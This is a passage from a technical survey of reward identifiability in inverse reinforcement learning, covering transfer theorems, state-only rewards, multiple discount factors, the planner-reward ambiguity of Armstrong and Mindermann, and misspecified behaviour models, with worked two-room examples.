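In the two-room world, the rewards with v = 0 and v(Right) = 5 are at distance 0 when γ = 0.9 and at distance 0.98 when γ = 0. Rewards that fit an optimal policy can be far apart even before anything changes. For example, with the policy "switch in Left, stay in Right", raising the penalty for switching in Right from 1 to 100 changes the reward by a distance of 0.67.

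### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor changes at all, rewards that fit the same behaviour can have different optimal policies in the new environment. For any observed behaviour, some pairs of fitting rewards are at or arbitrarily close to the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment, so at least one reward in each such pair must be about half that distance or more from the true reward. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions never affect where it goes next.

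The same conclusions hold if the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state. Here the proof uses rewards r(s,a,s') that also depend on the next state. An observer can redistribute such a reward across next states without changing the average reward of any action in any state. The agent's behaviour depends only on these averages, so an observer can't detect the redistribution from behaviour. In the two-room world, switching in Left always leads to Right, so the reward for switching in Left and staying there can be any number because this never happens. If the door later sticks once in every hundred attempts, a reward of 1,000 for staying in Left adds 10 to the average reward for trying the door, and a reward of −1,000 subtracts 10.

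Skalse and Abate give an example in which every outcome occurs during the observation. An agent moves on a slippery grid, where the action "right" takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, so both average 1 for the action "right". Each reward gives the leftward moves the same numbers with opposite signs and gives 0 for moving straight up or down, so the averages are also equal for the other three actions. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent only moves straight, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

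Limiting the reward to states and actions rules out rearrangement, but shaping then causes the same problem. The fitted reward r(s,a) includes the average of v over next states under the old probabilities. When the door sticks once in a hundred attempts, the fitted reward still subtracts 0.9·X for trying to enter Right, but the expected amount added back falls to 0.891·X. Each attempt therefore lowers the agent's expected return by 0.009·X.

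The proofs work for a change of any size. They start from any fitting reward R and find a second reward, R†, that has no effect on behaviour in the old environment but does affect it in the new one. Every reward of the form R + α·R† then fits the observations, whatever the number α. In the new environment, the R† term outweighs R when α is large and positive, and a large negative α nearly reverses the preferences that a large positive α produces. A smaller change to the environment only means that α has to be larger in magnitude. If the change affects the transition probabilities of every action, then for any chosen reward, including the exact opposite of the true one, some fitting reward matches it in the new environment.

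Skalse and Abate show that a reward fitted with a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies in any environment, including the original one.

These worst-case results depend on allowing rewards of any size. An observer with good reason to think that v differs by at most 5 between the rooms could use the fitted reward at γ = 0.89, since the predicted probability of switching in Left would be wrong by only about a percentage point. Skalse and Abate also discuss observers who know that some rewards are more likely than others. If the true reward is probably simple and the observer looks for a simple one, the result may be much better than the worst case. But the observer has to get this knowledge from something other than the behaviour.

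### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stronger restriction removes the freedom altogether in some environments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and restricts the fitted reward in the same way.

Suppose two state-only rewards fit the same soft-optimal policy. They differ by v(s) − γ·E[v(s')]. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[v(s')] must be the same for every action in a given state. In the two-room world, one action leads to Left and the other to Right, so v(Left) = v(Right). The rewards then differ only by a constant, so the observer can safely use either in another environment.

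Fu and colleagues extend this argument with a condition on the environment. They call two states linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. They conclude that a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if all states are linked. They also prove a converse, that a reward must be state-only if it produces the same behaviour as a state-only true reward under all transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) likewise show that transfer to new transition probabilities and safety limits is guaranteed only if the observer recovers the reward up to a constant.

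The linking condition is enough in deterministic environments but not in random ones. Suppose both actions lead to Left or Right with probability 0.5 each. The rooms are linked, but the actions have the same effect, so a soft-optimal agent chooses each with probability 0.5 under every state-only reward. Both actions give the same average E[v(s')] even if v(Left) and v(Right) differ. The argument holds only if v must be constant whenever all actions available in each state give the same E[v(s')].

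### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier's score for a step is

g(s) + γ·h(s') − h(s),

where h absorbs the shaping and g serves as the reward. With an unrestricted score for each state and action, the best classifier recovers log π(a|s), the reward with v = 0. Fu and colleagues found that this version often just encouraged the learner to imitate the expert after the environment had changed.

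The first test of the method used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. A policy trained on the unrestricted reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

In a second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the researchers moved the wall after fitting the reward. Only the state-only version of their method led the agent to the goal consistently. The unrestricted versions rewarded the old route, which was now blocked.

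The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to move differently. Averaged over five runs, the ant scored 130.3 when trained on the fitted state-only reward, and it learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. It scored −58.8 when it reused the original policy and 315.5 when trained on the true reward, so the fitted reward was useful but far from a full substitute.

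The state-only restriction can also lower the score when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running "half-cheetah", the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2. The difference was smaller on the intact ant, where the state-only version scored 1,089.3 and the unrestricted version 1,238.6.

### Why transfer sometimes fails

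Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several later studies in which rewards from this method transferred poorly. They call the linking condition too restrictive and hard to check, and propose another. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between the n states under the agent's policy, and I the identity matrix. Their condition is that P − I has rank n − 1, meaning that n − 1 of its rows are linearly independent. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support the result. They conclude that the method itself does not cause the poor transfer.

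The rank condition cannot support that conclusion, because P averages over the agent's actions and so does not show whether the actions differ. When both actions lead to either of the two rooms with equal probability, P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires, but every state-only reward fits.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence. They compared two standard training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from data collected by the current policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses older data. In three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, the best combination was to infer the reward with PPO and then train on it in the new environment with SAC. This performed almost as well as training on the true reward in all five tests, while rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends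 the same combination. At least some of the reported failures therefore seem to come from the training algorithm.

Better training doesn't help if the true reward depends on the action. For the agent with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, no state-only reward fits, so the observer can at least detect the problem. The observer can't detect it for an agent that heads for Right with probability 0.8 from both rooms. At γ = 0.9, a reward that is 1.54 higher in Right fits this agent, but so does the reward with v = 0, under which the agent likes the actions it usually takes. If γ falls to 0, the agent should choose each action half the time under the state-only reward, but still choose the action that leads to Right 80% of the time under the other. The observer can't tell the two rewards apart from behaviour at γ = 0.9, but could with a record of behaviour at γ = 0.

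## Narrowing the set with further observations

One record of an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows. A second record of the same agent can separate them if the agent discounts the future differently or if its actions lead to different states.

### One agent with two discount factors

Suppose the observer has records of a soft-optimal agent in the two-room world at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0, with the same reward and λ = 1 in both:

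| Discount factor | Switch in Left | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their action values. At γ = 0 only the immediate rewards count, so in Left switching pays log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 relative to staying. At γ = 0.9 the log-odds of switching are 1.386. The increase of 1.792 comes entirely from later rewards, so

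0.9 · (v(Right) − v(Left)) = 1.792,

and Right is worth 1.991 more than Left. The log-odds of staying in Right rise by the same 1.792, from 0.405 to 2.197. Putting this difference into the formula for all rewards that fit a random policy leaves a single reward, up to an added constant. If staying in Left has a reward of zero, the rewards are:

| Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right | Switch in Right |
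|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.405 | 1.703 | 1.298 |

The agent gets 1.70 more reward for a step in Right than for the same action in Left, and each switch reduces its reward by 0.41. In Left, it gets less reward for switching than for staying, but it switches to reach Right. The four selection rules compared earlier for this policy all gave switching in Left a higher reward than staying there, so all four would have been wrong about this agent.

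### The value-distinguishing condition

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take two environments with the same states and actions, discount factors γ and γ̃, and possibly different transition probabilities. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equations

w(s) − γ·E[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[w̃(s')], for every state s and action a,

hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. (Ẽ is the average under the second environment's transitions.) Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the condition means that only a constant can count as shaping in both environments at once. Their theorem states that if a pair is value-distinguishing and two soft-optimal agents share a reward, the two policies determine that reward up to a constant.

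For the proof, write the reward once from each policy, using the formula for a random policy, and set the two expressions equal:

λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')] = λ·log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[ṽ(s')].

The only unknowns to the observer are the two value functions, so this is a system of linear equations in v and ṽ. Subtracting one solution from another cancels the logarithms and leaves functions w and w̃ that satisfy the equations in the definition. One of these functions must then be constant, which forces the other to be constant too. The observer therefore knows v up to a constant, and the formula gives the reward from v, also up to a constant.

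In the two-room world with γ = 0.9 and γ̃ = 0, staying in Left gives 0.1·w(Left) = w̃(Left), and switching from Left gives w(Left) − 0.9·w(Right) = w̃(Left). Together these equations imply w(Left) = w(Right), so the condition holds.

Checking the definition by hand is impractical in a larger environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the check to computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a, formed by placing I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, where P_a and P̃_a contain the action's transition probabilities. With n states, the policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

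If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into one matrix, must have rank n − 1. The values of the two discount factors do not matter, as long as they differ. According to Rolland and colleagues, this rank condition is also the condition under which a single record determines a state-only reward, provided that such a reward fits the record.

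Both groups tested the result numerically. Cao and colleagues reused their random environment with ten states and five actions, where they had failed to recover the reward from a single policy, and added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the one for 0.95. The search now recovered the true reward, up to a constant, from all six starting guesses, with errors about a tenth as large as before. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. The rank condition also held in a grid of 100 cells when the two agents had the same discount factor but different chances of a random move (0.4 and 0.2).

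### When another environment does not help

Suppose four rooms, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring, and every action moves the agent to one of the two neighbouring rooms. Whatever the agent does, it is in an even-numbered room on every second step. A bonus for even-numbered rooms therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, and changing the discount factor cannot reveal the bonus.

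Rolland and colleagues prove this more generally for exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that change independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If the state of the two-room world included the weather, an observer could never learn how much the agent enjoys sunshine for its own sake. Adding agents in other climates would not help, and the observer would need an environment in which the agent could affect the weather.

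An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need that information. Rolland and colleagues show how to test whether all the rewards that fit the existing observations give the same policy in a new environment. If they do, observing an agent there would not narrow the set further. They tried the test on a grid in which a random wind pushes the agent, with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. After they had observed four agents, each under a different wind pattern, observing more agents added no information. The observations still did not identify the reward, but a policy trained on the fitted reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced.

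Knowing the form of the reward can also help. In a model of investment by firms whose productivity varies for reasons outside their control, the matrix for two firms had rank 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, and the two policies determined all three weights exactly. Not even an added constant was left undetermined, because no combination of the three quantities is the same in every state.

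### Choosing environments for an optimal agent

An ordinary optimal agent does not reveal how much better one action is than another, so the observer has to choose environments that make it possible to measure this difference from the agent's choices. Amin and Singh give a method for doing this when rewards depend only on the state and the observer can set the transition probabilities freely.

The method first finds the best and worst states. It groups the states into pairs and lets the agent choose between staying in its current state and moving to the other. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.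 On a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, if the agent stays, the state's reward is at least 1 − α. By adjusting α, the observer halves the range of possible rewards each time.

In the earlier three-room example, where one room's reward could lie between 0 and 1, seven gambles narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01. The searches for all states run in parallel, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 environments are enough.

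The result still doesn't determine the reward's units, and it assumes that the reward isn't constant, since a constant reward fits any behaviour in any number of environments.

Few observers can set every transition probability. For an observer with a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of rewards that still fit the behaviour. They tested an approximation of this method in simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where the observer could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and selection rule left an error above 5 in some cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 with mazes chosen this way and 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random.

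An observer can also change the reward by a known amount. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who brings the same unknown reward to many tasks, each of which adds a known reward. Suppose an optimal agent stays in Right until someone offers it 0.7 per step to be in Left. Right is then worth 0.7 per step more to it than Left. Because the offer is in known units, it fixes the scale of the reward and leaves only the constant ambiguous. If the learner chooses the tasks, it can search all states at once, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as log(1/ε), however many states there are.

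If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward. For example, the same task might come up every day, and the learner could then do well by copying one demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, which are tasks where the learner's policy earns at least ε less than the person's would. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. After each mistake, the person's demonstration rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

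With d unknown reward weights, each between −1 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1)·log(4√d/ε) mistakes. For 20 weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 4,400, which is a lot for a person to tolerate. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that on such a sequence, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d·log(1/ε).

### Behaviour near a deadline

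The observer may not need a second environment if the agent has a fixed number of steps. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, much as if its discount factor were falling. For the reward recovered above, with γ = 0.9 and no further reward after the last step, the soft-optimal policies are:

| Steps left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
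| 2 | 0.755 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.898 |
| No deadline | 0.800 | 0.900 |

With one step left, the agent behaves as it does at γ = 0, so the observer can infer the differences between immediate rewards in each room. With two steps left, the log-odds of switching in Left are 1.533 higher. This increase is 0.9 times the difference between the rooms' values at the last step, so the difference is 1.703. Many two-step runs starting in Left are therefore enough to recover the whole reward up to a constant.

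Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed soft-optimal agents with a deadline in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to tasks with a known reward at the end. They give two conditions that together are enough to determine a stationary reward up to a constant:

- From the starting state, the agent must have some chance of being in any state when it takes its last action.
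- Different sequences of actions must produce n linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits to the n states.

In a two-step run from Left, the discounted visit counts for Left and Right are (1.9, 0) if the first action is to stay and (1, 0.9) if it is to switch. These vectors are linearly independent, so both conditions hold. If only the first condition holds, more than one stationary reward still fits, even after allowing for a constant.

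Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 steps are enough in a deterministic environment if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state in at most d moves. No deadline is long enough in the ring of four rooms, because each deadline fixes whether the agent takes its last action in an even-numbered or an odd-numbered room.

### Small errors in the data

A pair of environments can satisfy the condition and still be of little use. At γ = 0.89, the earlier rewards with v(Right) = 0 and v(Right) = 5 predict almost the same behaviour. Even if the observer knew the policy at γ = 0.9 exactly, they would need about 8,000 visits to Left for the difference in how often the agent is predicted to switch there to reach two standard errors, whereas at γ = 0 a few visits are usually enough.

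Cao and colleagues point to a general measure of this problem, which is the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second smallest. The smallest is always zero because of the undetermined constant. The larger the ratio, the more an error in the estimated policies can distort the reward. In the two-room world, the ratio is 2.8 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0, and 360 for 0.9 and 0.89.

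Errors in the transition probabilities can also mislead the observer about whether the condition holds, because a tiny change in a matrix can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safe margin based on the second-smallest singular value. The condition is certain to hold for the true probabilities if no estimated transition matrix is off by more than 0.45 in the first of these cases, or 0.004 in the second. (The error here is the largest factor by which the difference between the true and estimated matrices can stretch a vector.)

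Tasks with a deadline need more data because the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each step. Shehab and colleagues used millions of runs in their grid experiment and give a bound on the error in each log-probability. For an action with probability 0.1, the bound requires about 22,000 visits to the same state at the same step to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The usual normal approximation gives about 3,500. Either figure applies separately to each of more than a thousand combinations of cell and step in their grid, and the agent seldom reaches some of them.

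### Whether the reward and the discount factors are right

All of these methods assume that the records they combine come from one reward, and the observer can partly check this assumption against the records themselves. When the rank condition holds, two policies in an environment with n states and k actions provide n·(k − 2) + 1 more equations than the observer needs. This leaves 31 spare equations in Cao and colleagues' random environment but only one in the two-room world, where the value difference computed from Left must equal the one computed from Right if both policies share a reward.

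Suppose the agent's penalty for switching disappears between the two records. At γ = 0 it then chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both rooms. The observer calculates a value difference of 1.54 from Left and 2.44 from Right, and can conclude that no single reward fits both records. Suppose instead that the penalty remains, but the reward for whichever action leads to Right rises by 1. At γ = 0 the agent now switches in Left with probability 0.64 and stays in Right with probability 0.80. Both calculations give a value difference of 0.88, so the observer gets no sign that the reward has changed. The fitted reward for switching in Left is 0.595 higher than for staying, although it was 0.405 lower when the agent produced the first record.

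A wrong discount factor can be just as hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that share a reward but have unknown discount factors. It shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the agents' policies, or one does that is unique up to a constant but may be false.

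The second outcome occurs in the two-room world if the observer assumes that the second record, made at γ = 0, came from an agent with γ = 0.5. A reward still fits both records perfectly, but it makes the reward for switching in Right 1.51 higher than for staying there, when it is really 0.41 lower. In experiments with more than two agents, Yao and colleagues found that only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so a third record may reveal the mistake.

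If the reward may change from step to step, a deadline no longer helps narrow the set, because v can also differ at every step. A rule for choosing among the rewards that fit may still be enough to predict behaviour. Shehab and colleagues used a rule that picks a reward with as few features as possible. They applied it to an exact policy in one grid, then predicted behaviour in two altered grids, one with added barriers and one with cells that tend to trap the agent. The predictions had log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.244, where higher is better. The true rewards gave −1.250 and −1.222, and reusing the original policy gave −1.285 and −1.302.

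## When it is unknown how rational the agent is

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into a policy, for example optimally or soft-optimally, and has only had to infer the reward. But real agents make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. An agent that stays in Left may prefer Left, or it may prefer Right and wrongly believe that the door is locked. An observer who must infer both the reward and the agent's competence faces more ambiguity than in any case above, and observing the agent in more environments does not remove it.

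### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Examples are choosing optimally and always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. An explanation of a deterministic policy π is a pair of a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p return π whatever the reward. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward. Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't help, because the planner can also return whatever the agent does there.

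Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any deterministic policy and that nobody would accept as an account of what an agent wants:

| Planner | Reward | Agent's loss at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Return the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for every action | 0 |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for observed actions, 0 for others | 0 |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for observed actions, 0 for others | 1 |

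The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the pair above it, and the two negations cancel. The pairs also imply different levels of competence. An agent with the zero reward or the reward for observed actions never makes a mistake, while an agent with the negated reward makes one at every step.

Someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf could try to choose a policy that does tolerably well under every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this achieves little. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let M be the most that any policy can lose under any reward, compared with the best policy for that reward. Then every policy loses at least M/2 under some reward.

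The proof again compares a reward R with its negative, −R. Suppose the values of the best and worst policies under R differ by M. If the chosen policy is at least M/2 below the best, it loses at least M/2 under R. Otherwise it is at least M/2 above the worst. The worst policy under R is the best under −R, so the chosen policy loses at least M/2 under −R. In the one-state world with actions A and B and γ = 0.9, M is 20. Choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin limits the loss to 10, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

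### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann, again measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program, argue that this approach fails here.

In the shortest pair that fits the policy, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a short program then turns the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If these conversions add at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Similarly, negating both the planner and the reward in any pair changes its length by at most c bits. A plausible account of a person's reward therefore has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

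Both results are proven only for programming languages in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages qualify. One could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program.

The size of c also matters, because explanations of "about the same length" can differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, and 20 bits about a million to 1. The theorems do not rule out that the true pair is short enough, compared with its rivals, to be the most probable.

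To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the shortest one. They give informal arguments but no proof. A reasonable pair must specify each human bias in detail. For example, people change what they will pay for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and between people, and the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. A reasonable pair therefore contains information that the policy does not. Centuries of work on human rationality have also not produced a simple recipe for separating goals from errors.

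An observer who wants to help the agent has to separate the reward from the planner and use it alone, so the choice of split affects what the observer does. Physics also splits its explanations, into laws and the initial conditions they act on, and one could move all the complexity into one part and leave the other trivial. This doesn't undermine physics, as one objection suggests it should, because a physicist who wants to predict events can use any split that gives the right predictions.

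Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help. Counting running time would penalise the reward for observed actions if the planner had to run the policy once for each available action to find the rewarded one, as a greedy planner does. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner with access to the reward's program can recognise the program and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an explanation could still use the zero reward in some states and the reward for observed actions in others.

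### What could separate the reward from the planner

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about likely rewards and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. No amount of observation can establish these assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares them to an "empathy machine". People's goals and their expectations of how others pursue goals evolved together, so empathy helps them predict each other. This success depends on the observers as well as the people they observe, and a machine without the same assumptions would not share it.

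Most people seem to know what they want and can tell an observer, but speaking is also an action, so the theorem covers a policy that includes speech. If someone in Left says "I would rather be in Right", an observer can explain the sentence by a wish to be in Right and a habit of honesty, or by the opposite wish and a habit of saying the reverse. Hardly anyone would take the second explanation seriously, which suggests that a mild assumption of sincerity is enough in ordinary cases, though it is still an assumption about the planner.

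Others hope to find the answer by examining how the agent works internally. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens would beat. She calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. In this hand, each reward is the negative of the other, and she would call in either case.

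Her decision procedure could distinguish them. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer must know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of a human brain would help only if one also had a function for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Internal evidence does rule out many planners, so the observer needs fewer assumptions, though still some. For example, if the mechanism visibly compares outcomes, the planner can't be one that ignores its reward.

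The same choice arises when someone influences the agent. If a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an observer who assumes the person is rational concludes that they wanted it. Another observer can assume that the person's reward did not change and conclude that the advertisement disrupted their planning, which also predicts the purchase.

### Learning the agent's biases

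Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, even though the student only underestimated the work.

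Their two methods both assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each adds a further assumption. The first assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The second assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It trains a neural network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

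Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of agent in random 14-by-14 grids. Six were an optimal agent and five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first column of results comes from an exact planning algorithm that assumes a nearly optimal agent, and the other two come from the learned planners:

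| Agent | Exact planner, optimality assumed | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural planner's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. This is true for the agents without noise, where even a slightly wrong exact model did better than the learned planners. For the noisy agents, the exact model often failed badly, and on average the learned planners did better. When Shah and colleagues used the same neural network for every method, assuming optimality averaged 67% and assuming noisy optimality averaged 80%, both below the learned planners.

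Another comparison by Shah and colleagues bears directly on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When they trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from optimal behaviour, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet for the optimal agent, this version predicted actions in grids with new walls better than any other, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the version that started from optimal behaviour. The observer could not have discovered that the rewards were wrong by testing predictions.

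These were simulations in which the researchers knew the true rewards. With people, someone has to decide which rewards count as known, and people may have different biases in different tasks.

A bias can even help the observer infer the reward, if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

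### How wrong the behaviour model may be

An observer who assumes a behaviour model will get it at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate study which errors are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if every reward the observer might fit still ranks all policies in the environment in the same order as the true reward.

The soft-optimal model is robust only to a wrong entropy weight λ. A wrong weight is harmless because multiplying the reward and λ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. If the agent's weight is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the fitted reward is half the true one, apart from shaping, and ranks policies the same way.

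To see why no other error is harmless, suppose the fitted reward ranks all policies correctly. Then it must be c times the true reward for some positive c, apart from changes that do not affect soft-optimal behaviour, such as shaping. The observed policy is soft-optimal for the fitted reward with weight λ, so the agent is soft-optimal for the true reward with weight λ/c.

Even confusing two standard models can reverse a conclusion. Take an agent that applies the softmax function to ordinary optimal action values, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Let either action in Left pay 0.1, staying in Right pay 0 and switching in Right pay −5. In Left, staying has an action value of 1 and switching 0.1, so the agent stays with probability 0.71. In Right it stays with probability 0.98. An observer who assumes that this agent is soft-optimal with λ = 1, and sets v = 0, obtains these returns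 from Left:

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Left | 1 | −3.41 |
| Switch to Right and stay there | 0.1 | −1.39 |

The observer concludes that the agent would do better to leave Left, and every other reward that fits the behaviour gives the same ranking. The observer makes this mistake by treating the agent's indecision in Left as something it enjoys. This supposed enjoyment, an entropy of 0.60 per step, accounts for more than all of the room's attraction.

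Observers who assume the Bayesian model can also get its noise level wrong without affecting the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that if observers only need the optimal policies, the model works for a much wider range of agents, including any that gives every action some probability and gives the highest probability to exactly the optimal actions. The observer in effect reads off the most common action in each state. Soft-optimal agents do not always qualify, because they may favour a worse action that leads to a state with more room for randomness.

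The optimal model must hold exactly, even if the observer only wants to find the optimal policies. Under this model, the actions the agent takes are exactly the optimal ones. If the agent sometimes takes a worse action, or never takes one of several equally good actions, the observer is wrong about which actions are optimal.

A nearly correct model of the agent can still lead to a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. However small an error in the policy is allowed, some pair of rewards gives policies that differ by no more than that error, even though the rewards are almost the maximum distance apart. For example, under the two opposite rewards from earlier, 0.001 and −0.001 for being in Right, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 chooses the action that leads to Right with probability 0.5002 and 0.4998, respectively.

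The proof relies on rewards close to zero, and Skalse and Abate point out that observers may have good reason to exclude such rewards. An observer would not confuse an agent that chooses Right 71% of the time with one that avoids it. The result is more worrying for agents whose behaviour is close to random. Errors caused by wrong transition probabilities or discount factors are harder to dismiss, because the transfer results showed that they do not depend on the reward being small.

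### Agents whose preferences change with time

All the standard models assume exponential discounting, with the same factor γ at every step. Studies of human choice often favour hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some k > 0. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what the behaviour of such agents reveals about their rewards.

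Their example is an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

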